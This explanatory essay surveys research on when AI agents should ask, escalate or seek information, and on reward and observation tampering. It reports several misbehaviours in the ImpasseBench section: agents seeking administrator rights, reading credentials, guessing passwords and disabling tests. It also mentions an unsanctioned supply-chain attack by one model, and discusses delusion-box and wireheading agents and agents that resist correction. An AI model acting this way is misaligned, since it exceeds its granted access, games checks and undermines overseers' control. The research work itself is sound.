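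In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without that deadline. Tang and colleagues call this second fact a *twin*, a fact that has the same form as one that matters but is not useful to know.

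They use an optimization program to work out which facts matter. Let $\ell(x;\theta)$ be the loss from using plan $x$ in problem $\theta$. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. If $\theta$ is the problem without fact $h$ and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it, the *regret* from not knowing $h$ is

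$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

This is the loss an agent still risks with the safest plan. Unlike the value of information, it can be calculated without a probability for $h$. It is zero when the same plan is best either way, however important the fact seems. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent loses nothing by not asking. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth knowing.

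Four models took the test. The last column is the share of tasks on which nobody could have carried out the model's first plan:

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Unworkable first plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

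The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. The operator volunteered some of those facts. Counting only facts that a model asked about, the shares were 36 to 39 percent and 27 to 31 percent, so the preference for useful facts was still weak. When Tang and colleagues gave the models every fact at the start, only 5 to 28 percent of their plans were unworkable, which suggests that the models could usually solve the problem once they had the facts but didn't gather enough of them on their own.

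The preference for relevant facts over their twins disappeared on the 17 largest tasks for which the researchers could prove the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions there, 11.2 per task, but learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins.

The models could have chosen their questions better, because they were able to run an optimization program themselves. An agent could draft a plan, check for each vehicle how much worse the plan would be if that vehicle had to return an hour earlier, and ask first about the vehicle that made the most difference. Tang and colleagues propose ranking questions by regret as a next step but have not tested it. This would work less well for rules that nothing in the records suggests, such as a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride, because the agent would have to think of the rule first.

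The agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which hid much of the difference between them. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. Submitting a plan to see whether it fails is a way to gather information. It works fairly well if somebody checks the plan before anyone acts on it, but it is dangerous if a driver sets out on the first plan.

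Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user, a language model with a simple prompt, left it out 7 percent of the time. The researchers therefore built a simulated operator that imitates people's terseness and used it for the main results. Tests with more forthcoming simulated users may overstate how well agents would do with real users.

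These numbers are limited evidence because each model attempted each task once with its questions and once with all the facts, three of the four models are lighter "Flash" models, and the work is still in progress.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied requests whose ambiguity may not matter. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a meeting with "Sam", and the company has two Sams. If both are free at three o'clock, and a booking that includes both would be acceptable, the assistant can go ahead. It should ask if no single booking would suit every reading of the request, and suggest a change if the request is impossible. The models could identify cases that called for a question or a change. But they also asked or suggested changes when an acceptable action was already available, so agents can ask too much as well as too little.

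### Stopping when only a person can help

In HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide, agents often failed to find out what they needed to know. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens after an agent has found out. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 software repairs that an agent could make and adds faults to the agent's environment. Six of the twelve faults are persistent barriers that only someone else can remove, such as a source file the agent isn't allowed to change. Other faults clear when the agent tries again, so an agent that gives up at the first error also does badly.

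For each persistent barrier, Chen and colleagues wrote rules for when the agent has seen enough to know it needs help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a read-only folder. By the fifth step, the system had blocked the agent's edit, shown that the folder belonged to the administrator, and blocked the agent's attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept trying to write to the folder. It then tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and stopped only after using all 80 steps.

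Chen and colleagues ran eight models with and without a tool for escalating to a person, 19,371 runs in total. In runs with a persistent barrier, the agents nearly always collected enough evidence. They did so 98.6 percent of the time without the tool, after an average of 7.5 steps. What they did next was very different:

| After the evidence was sufficient | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
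| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made at least one unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Every unsafe request that the researchers detected on these tasks, such as guessing passwords or tampering with the tests, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. By then, the agent could learn almost nothing from trying the same locked file again.

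The researchers used their own rules to decide when the model had "enough evidence", so it may not have drawn the conclusion by that point, but 39 further calls is still a lot. Even without the new tool, the agents could stop by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The tool also came with an instruction to hand over persistent problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of being told that handing over was acceptable.

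The effect varied widely by model. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 but was already zero for both GPT-5.6 models. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 19.7 percent of its runs, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor. When it detected patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, it reminded the model to review what it could still do. In a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the model's escalation rate from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. When a script removed the barrier after each accepted request, the share of finished repairs rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. The monitor made almost no difference on tasks with no fault.

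The escalation tool led to some needless requests. In ten runs, an agent handed over the task without completing any of it, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent. This loss is modest compared with the drop in wasted effort, but it would matter more where temporary faults are common and people are slow to reply.

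A good request also has to tell the person what they need to know. A language model judge rated 74.1 percent of the requests sufficient for someone to act on. Almost all named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7 percent did not fully describe what the agent had already done. Whoever took over might have to read the whole record to find out what still needed checking.

### Training better questions

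In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models that were only prompted to ask for clarification either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They therefore train models with separate rewards for the decision to ask and the quality of the question.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how far the answer moves a model's beliefs towards what the user really wants. They trained a small language model, the clarifier, to sit beside an agent that handles customer service. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier can ask the user a question or stay silent. During training, the researchers know the user's real goal $G$, written out as $L$ tokens (words or parts of words). If $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the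 question and $A$ the answer, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\big]$$

The clarifier itself estimates the probability of each token of the real goal, first without the exchange and then with it. Its average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 after 200 training steps. A reward of 0.15 means that an exchange makes each token of the goal about 16 percent more likely on average.

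In training, the clarifier writes several candidate questions, a simulated user answers each one, and the clarifier becomes more likely to ask questions like the ones that scored best. The simulated user reveals a detail only if the question is specific. Otherwise, the clarifier could get the reward by asking a generic question and letting the user explain everything.

This reward discourages needless questions because staying silent scores zero, while an irrelevant exchange tends to make the real goal harder to predict, which gives a negative score. With one agent, Qwen3-8B, an untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the success rate from 15.4 to 14.9 percent. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and the success rate rose to 17.8 percent. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability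 before it. The clarifier trained this way asked 2.4 questions per task, and the success rate fell to 12.8 percent.

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. All five improved, but the test was small. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on 50 airline tasks (fewer than three extra successes) and 1.4 points on 115 shopping tasks (fewer than two). More questions might not have helped much, because Qwen3-8B succeeded on only 18 percent of tasks even when it knew the user's full intent from the start.

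The method needs the user's real goal during training, which is seldom available outside a simulation. It also rewards the agent for learning any part of the goal, even if knowing it wouldn't change what the agent does. *InfoPO* comes closer to the value of information by rewarding exchanges that measurably change the agent's next action, although a changed action isn't always a better one. *Asking What Matters* trains a clarifier with rewards that reflect how much a detail affects the task and whether the user could realistically supply it. On incomplete software requests, the clarifier matched GPT-5's success rate with 41 percent fewer questions.

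The share of vague requests that an agent asks about is weak evidence that it asks when it should, because an agent that questions everything would score 100 percent. *CLEAT* (2026) introduces a training method whose agent asked about 85.6 percent of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 84 percent of the time overall. Other agents with similar asking rates chose correctly much less often.

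Trinh and colleagues trained on a simpler reward. The agent gets 0.3 for each question that hits a gap and loses 0.1 for each miss, and at the end it also gets the share of gaps it found. On a task with four gaps, finding one more therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15 percent. Although this reward allows about five misses for every hit, the trained model, Qwen3 32B, improved in both precision and recall on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database queries also helped it ask better questions about repairs, and vice versa. This suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps, but the test had only 30 tasks of each kind.

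### Choosing questions by simulation

An agent can also improve its questions without training by calculating how useful each one would be before asking it. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, did this with a version of the game Battleship. A captain has at most 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board.

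Their method relies on *Monte Carlo* sampling, which replaces an exact calculation with a large number of random examples:

1. Generate many boards that fit what the captain has seen, and give more weight to those that fit the partner's answers.
2. Have a language model propose up to ten questions and turn each into a short program that can answer it for any board.
3. Run each program on the sampled boards to find $p$, the weighted share of boards for which the answer is yes, and pick the question with the highest expected information gain.
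4. Compare the best shot now with the best shot after an answer, and either ask or shoot.

If the partner gives a wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected information gain in step 3 is

$$H(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p) - H(\varepsilon)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $q$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a question that splits the boards evenly gains 0.53 bits, which is the most possible. One that gets a yes on a tenth of the boards gains 0.21 bits, and one with the same answer on every board gains nothing.

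In step 4, the captain calculates the value of information by looking one step ahead. The captain asks a question if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer is greater than the chance of a hit now. For example, if the best shot has a 40 percent chance and an answer would raise that to 50 percent on average, the captain asks, because 0.95 times 50 is 47.5, which is more than 40. Once any shot has at least a 95 percent chance, the captain never asks.

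Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak model, wasted 18.5 percent of its questions on things it could already have worked out. Choosing questions by simulation cut that to 0.2 percent. But its score for hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03, because it made poor use of the answers. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above the 0.72 that GPT-5 scored on its own. It also beat human players in 82 percent of matched comparisons on the same boards, up from 8 percent. The agents in ImpasseBench also had trouble turning good information into good decisions.

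The step 4 rule also stopped weak models from using nearly all their questions at the start. But it doesn't account for anyone's patience. Questions don't count as moves in this game, so apart from the limit of 15, only the factor of 0.95 discourages asking.

The method works well in Battleship because the rules are exact and a program can generate possible boards. Grand and colleagues got similar gains in *Guess Who?*, but that game also has a known set of faces, whereas nobody can easily list every meaning a company might give to "quick". Grand and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to build their own models of the world. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from choosing questions or shots by simulation, so stronger models may already do something similar.

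Better questions can't prevent every kind of failure, because information protects people only if it affects what the agent does. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines this behavior as an alignment failure.

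## What happens when an agent is rewarded for becoming certain?

The customer-service clarifier earned its reward by asking questions that made the user's real goal easier to predict. A designer could go further and reward an agent for becoming certain about its surroundings in general, without tying that knowledge to any decision, as with a surveillance robot whose findings nobody can foresee. But "certainty" could refer to several quantities, and agents behave very differently depending on which one they maximize.

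Suppose the agent at the tiger's doors, whose hearing is 85 percent accurate, can also stare at a blank wall or watch a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random. The *surprise* of an observation with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so each picture has a surprise of 3 bits.

| Next observation | Chance of predicting it | Expected surprise | Expected information gain about the tiger |
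|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random screen | 12.5% | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Listening | 50% | 1 bit | 0.39 bits |

An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation will face the wall, because the wall is easy to predict. If it is rewarded for surprise, it will watch the screen, which is hard to predict. If it is rewarded for information gain, it will listen. An agent that used the value of information would also listen, but only if it still had a door to open, because otherwise what it heard couldn't affect its decision.

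### The dark room

An agent that earns its reward by predicting correctly does best where nothing happens. If it can change its surroundings, it can make them predictable. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for predicting traffic could block the road. Udupa and Fu's safety monitor could not do this because it could only query sensors. If it had been able to steer the robot it was watching, it could have become certain about the next failure by causing one.

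A prediction reward works better if the agent has to predict something hidden that it can't change. In the tiger problem, a reward for correctly naming the door that hides the tiger would make the agent listen, because listening raises its chance of being right from 50 to 85 percent, while the wall leaves it at 50. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) derives bounds on how much an agent loses by maximizing such a reward instead of information gain.

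The same problem arises in neuroscience. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimize *free energy*, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise of what they sense. Critics ask why, then, animals don't find a dark room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

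Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world. Suppose an animal outdoors sees one of 16 equally likely scenes, and its model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024. Although a dark room has less variety, each look at it would carry 10 bits of surprise for this animal, compared with about 4 for each scene outdoors. A cave animal has a different model, in which darkness is likely, so it stays in the cave.

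This works only if the model is slow to change, since an animal that quickly learned to expect darkness would soon stop being surprised by it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points to expectations that natural selection has built in, such as an aversion to dehydration. A robot has not evolved, so its designer would have to supply these expectations.

Thornton, an information theorist, objects that the principle that agents minimize surprise becomes true by definition if the agent can have any model at all. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, each with a pink blob in its picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the last recognizes a pink elephant and flees. Each is minimizing surprise under its own model. Friston answers that only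 one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that selection favors it. Even if this answer holds in biology, Thornton's objection is serious for engineers, because an instruction to minimize surprise doesn't determine what a robot will do until someone has chosen its model.

### Expected free energy

Avoiding dark rooms doesn't by itself explain why animals explore. *Active inference*, the part of Friston's theory that deals with choosing actions, scores each plan $\pi$ by its *expected free energy*. In bits, this is

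$$G(\pi) = -\,E[\text{information gain}] \;-\; E[\log_2 P(o)]$$

Here $P(o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ under the agent's preferences, so the agent treats what it wants as what it expects. It chooses the plan with the lowest $G$.

Suppose an agent in a dark room doesn't know which of four walls has the door. It can stay in the dark or turn on the light and see the door, and it chooses the action with the lower score. The five possible observations are darkness and the door on each of the four walls. If the agent has no preference among them, each has a preferred probability of 1/5 and adds 2.3 bits to the score. Turning on the light also provides 2 bits of information, which lowers its score to 0.3, compared with 2.3 for staying in the dark, so the agent turns on the light. Slate Star Codex quotes Friston giving the same answer in an interview. If the agent instead strongly prefers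 the dark, with a preferred probability of 0.9 for darkness and 0.025 for each view of the door, it stays in the dark, because staying scores 0.15 and turning on the light scores 3.3.

The formula has no separate weight for safety, unlike the reward for the car that probed other drivers. The designer can only penalize a bad outcome by giving it a low preferred probability, and the logarithm makes this penalty weak. Suppose a crash has a preferred probability of one in a million. A 1 percent chance of crashing then adds a penalty of only about 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 bits, so the agent would accept the risk to learn 0.3 bits. The preferred probability of a crash would have to be below about $10^{-30}$ for the same risk to outweigh 1 bit of information.

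### The noisy television

Researchers have also rewarded surprise deliberately, because it draws an agent towards things it hasn't yet learned to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari video games, using the reward

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

The agent sees image $x_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and $\phi$ turns the next image into a shorter description. The agent trains its prediction model as it plays, so familiar events gradually lose their reward.

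The agents never received the game score, but they outscored random play in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on the choice of $\phi$. In Breakout, for example, knocking out bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, and it also scores points.

Burda and colleagues then tested a well-known thought experiment in a nine-room maze with a task reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

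Even a perfect model can't predict a random channel, so changing the channel never stops being rewarding. Burda and colleagues note that a poor model or a partial view of the world can have the same effect. This gives an agent with degraded inputs the wrong incentive, because static from a failing camera would be more rewarding than a clear picture. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking because it earns the most curiosity reward without adding any value of information.

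*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem and its first proposed remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Suppose an agent's error in a new corridor falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, while its error at a noisy television stays at 1. The agent earns 0.5 and then 0.3 in the corridor, and nothing at the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new method from this idea, but still calls reliable exploration near such distractions an open problem.

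### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own observations can create a dark room instead of looking for one. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. With every action, the agent can give the box a program that rewrites the next observation. The paper compares four versions of the idealized agent AIXI, each with a different objective.

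**The reward-seeking agent** programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists, and $r$ its expected reward without using the box if it does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Ignoring it is worth at most $pr + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would always give the maximum reward. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

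$$p > pr + (1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold rises from two thirds when $r$ is 0.5 to 91 percent when $r$ is 0.9, so an agent that already does well may need more evidence before it cheats. The agent can leave the rest of its observations unchanged.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. If the box can fake this evidence in $n$ steps and reaching the real goal takes $l$ steps, the agent will use the box when its probability $p$ that the box exists is above $2^{\,n-l}$, and possibly at lower probabilities too. For example, if a robot could deliver a parcel in ten steps or use the box to fake a picture of the delivery in one, it would use the box once it was 0.2 percent sure that the box existed.

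The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to show something simple instead of the real observations, which it might have predicted wrongly.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility after history $h$ is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all worlds consistent with that history. A box that shows whatever the agent has programmed it to show can't help much, because every world containing such a box would produce the same observations. Only observations of the real world can tell those worlds apart. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent can't give itself new knowledge this way because it already knows what the box will show.

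Ring and Orseau offer "arguments" for these claims, not full proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is also narrower than the others. They argue only that an optimal version, which already knows the true environment, will not consistently use the box, though they expect a version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

### Seeking entropy and seeking information

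The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box, but Orseau acknowledges in the interview that it works only in deterministic worlds and that elsewhere it "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever."

The reason is that surprise combines epistemic uncertainty with irreducible chance. The measure of disagreement among models separates the two, with possible worlds in place of models. If the agent gives each world $\nu$ a probability $w_\nu$, and $\xi$ is the weighted average of the worlds' predictions, the expected information gain is

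$$\underbrace{H(\xi)}_{\text{expected surprise}} - \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,H(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}$$

A sound at the tiger's doors carries 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.39 bits are information and 0.61 bits are noise. All 3 bits of surprise from the random screen are noise.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes *entropy-seeking* agents, which maximize expected surprise, from *information-seeking* agents, which maximize expected information gain. The two are equivalent in deterministic worlds, which have no noise. In random worlds, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017) illustrates the difference in a small grid with one tile that produces random observations.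 The entropy-seeking agents got stuck on that tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

Entropy-seeking can also fail without random images if the world may end. In an example from Leike, an agent is equally likely to be in either of two worlds and can press one of two buttons. Button A reveals which world the agent is in, but works only 10 percent of the time. Button B shows a zero half the time in either world, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. If the button pressed shows nothing, the world ends. Looking one step ahead, an entropy-seeking agent values A at 0.43 and B at 0.5, so it presses B. An information-seeking agent, also looking one step ahead, would press A for an expected gain of 0.1 bits, despite a 90 percent chance of ending the world.

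### Knowledge for its own sake

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports the claim that such an agent would keep observing the real world, but it doesn't show that the agent would be safe.

Suppose an agent thinks a footbridge is equally likely to hold a loaded van or collapse under it. A sensor that is right 85 percent of the time would give 0.39 bits of information. Driving the van across would settle the question and give 1 bit. An agent rewarded only for information gain would send the van, even with people on the bridge, while one that used the value of information would first subtract the expected harm.

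Orseau and colleagues prove that their information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps. This is an advantage over agents that try everything, but it protects only the agent's own ability to learn. The agent also has some reason to spare people, since they are hard to predict and it could learn more from them later. But it would have the same reason to confine people and experiment on them, and that reason would weaken as the agent learned to predict them.

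The curious video-game agents also had only a weak reason to stay alive. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring." The agents avoided it because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had already learned to predict. A robot with the same objective might receive high rewards for its first few crashes because it had not yet learned to predict them.

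A knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to resist correction. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code and argue that the agent must prevent this to keep choosing its actions intelligently. An operator who tried to give it a safer objective would therefore threaten its learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes the original agent as completely autonomous, needing no teacher. The agent would therefore have no built-in reason to leave dangerous experiments to a mentor, or to accept a mentor's order to stop one.

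## When does an agent gain by tampering with its own observations?

The delivery robot can wipe the mud off its camera lens or stick a photograph over the lens. Both actions change the camera's output, and the robot may gain from either.

The robot is again 70 percent sure the road is clear. Crossing a clear road is still worth 10, driving in front of a car −100, and staying at the kerb 0. Now suppose a program scores the robot using images from the robot's own camera. It gives 10 when the image shows the far pavement up close and −100 when it shows a crash. The photograph shows the far pavement.

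| | Reward for the real outcome | Reward for the picture | Reward for the picture, if the robot stays put whatever it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mud | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wipe the lens | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Stick on the photograph | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last column shows how the two differ. Wiping is worth 7 only because the robot can act on what it sees, so if its next move is already settled, wiping is worth nothing. The photograph is worth 10 whatever the robot does next. We can therefore find out how an agent gains from changing its observation channel by holding its later actions fixed. If the gain disappears, it came from information, but any part that remains came from the changed reading itself.

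A gain of the second kind can come from an accurate observation. Suppose a robot has already crossed, but there is so much mud on the lens that the program can't determine where the robot is. Wiping the lens would also earn the robot 10, even if it did nothing afterwards, and the new picture would be accurate. The test shows why the agent benefits, but the designer still has to check whether the new reading is more accurate than the old one.

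The photograph also fixes the picture at one value, whatever is on the road, while wiping makes the picture depend more closely on the road. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes the same distinction for any variable that matters to an agent only as a source of information. Fixing such a variable at a chosen value is worth 0 to the agent, but choosing how it depends on the rest of the world can be worth more.

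### Drawing the incentives

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Round nodes stand for chance events, square nodes for the agent's decisions, and diamonds for utility, which is whatever the agent maximizes. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

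Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that some incentives can be read off such a diagram without any probabilities or payoffs. Their test for the value of information applies to a variable $X$ that the decision $D$ can't affect. Draw a dotted arrow from $X$ to $D$. The agent may benefit from knowing $X$ if and only if

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

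Here $U^D$ is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes when it decides, including $X$. The condition means that $X$ is still connected to those utility nodes once the agent's decision and its other observations are known. A known node blocks a connection that runs through it, unless both arrows along the connection point into that node. In that case, the node blocks the connection unless it, or something it causes, is known.

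One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which school they attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and the education affects their grade. In this imaginary group, gender affects none of these. Knowing the school helps the university predict the grade. Once it knows the school, knowing race doesn't improve the prediction, and knowing gender wouldn't help even without the school.

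The test for the value of control first removes the dotted arrows from observations that have no value. The agent may then benefit from controlling $X$ if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, still runs from $X$ to a utility node. But an agent can't always influence what it would benefit from controlling. A system that recommends posts for clicks would benefit from choosing its users' original opinions, but it can't affect them. An agent may have an incentive to use its decision to influence $X$ only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to utility. Such a path runs through the opinions users hold after reading the posts, so the system may gain by making people more emotional and their clicks easier to predict.

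Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the separate model doesn't learn the changed opinions.

Controlling the picture has value whether the robot wipes the lens or covers it, because the picture may affect utility through the robot's own next decision. The robot's motive depends on whether the picture can also affect utility by a path that avoids that decision. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule that if every path from an observation to utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

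An arrow in a diagram means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists or show how strong it is. If the diagram leaves out an arrow it should have, a dangerous design can look safe. The 2021 proofs in *Agent Incentives* cover only diagrams with a single decision.

### The path through the sensor

In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues write the observation at time $t$ as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the sensor. The reward depends on the observation, so an action $A_1$ can raise the next reward $R_2$ by two routes:

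$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

The left side shows the agent doing its job and the sensor registering it, while the right side shows the agent changing the sensor. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

An agent sometimes has to change a sensor to do its task, for example by turning a camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the sensor's setting outside the range the designers intended. The setting has to describe how the image relates to the things that matter for the task. If it described only whether the camera was working correctly, it would miss a photograph placed in front of the lens, because the camera would still be recording accurately.

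The worked example is a small grid containing a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent moves objects by walking into them, and it sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The intended solution is to step up, walk right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stop.

The grid also has a special square that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by returning to this square until fake diamonds fill every square it can see, then going to the goal area. The real diamond earns less because it can fill only one square of the goal.

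The fakes also hide the room from the agent, so it has a reason not to use them if it still needs to find its way. It has this reason only because it shares a camera with the reward program. If the reward program had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see the room. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which can rewrite everything an agent observes, is a more abstract version of the same problem.

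One remedy is a reward program that checks the agent's whole history. It could give reward only if the agent has made exactly the right moves, so the agent couldn't gain by tampering. But anyone who could write that program could program the moves directly. The remedies below are meant to let the agent find its own solution.

### Scoring the modelled state

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. Similarly, a person who cares about their dogs can be content that the dogs are resting in the kitchen without seeing them, and would not accept a film of happy dogs as a substitute.

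One of the paper's two examples has three hidden switches that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1 percent chance of a break at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 at each step if it correctly names the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Once it has learned the pattern, it can always work out the third switch from the other two. If it fakes its observations for 70 steps, a break at any of 40 of those steps would flip the answer, so its chance of being right falls to

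$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.98^{40}) \approx 0.72$$

and eventually to one half. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone. In the diagram, its observations now affect utility only through its decisions.

The agent's need for new information discourages it from tampering with its own observations. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned the model could predict every switch forever and would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard notes this exception and supports the general claim with examples instead of a proof.

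The designer also has to define utility before the agent has a model. In the example, the definition refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one switch. For a real agent, the definition might refer to John Smith's health. The agent would then have to find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it had learned, and it might fail to find them or misidentify them.

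Everitt and colleagues add that the program calculating the reward has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means "probably delivered" in the present model but "probably not delivered" after retraining. The same reward program would then encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that foresaw this might resist retraining. It would not have this reason to resist if it planned as though its present model would remain in use. The designer would still have to update the reward program along with the model.

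### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts from an agent that doesn't know what its designers value and treats each reward as evidence about their true utility function. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further changes, this agent makes exactly the same choices as one that maximizes the reward signal. It therefore has the same incentive to fake rewards, even though a fake reward provides no evidence about what people want.

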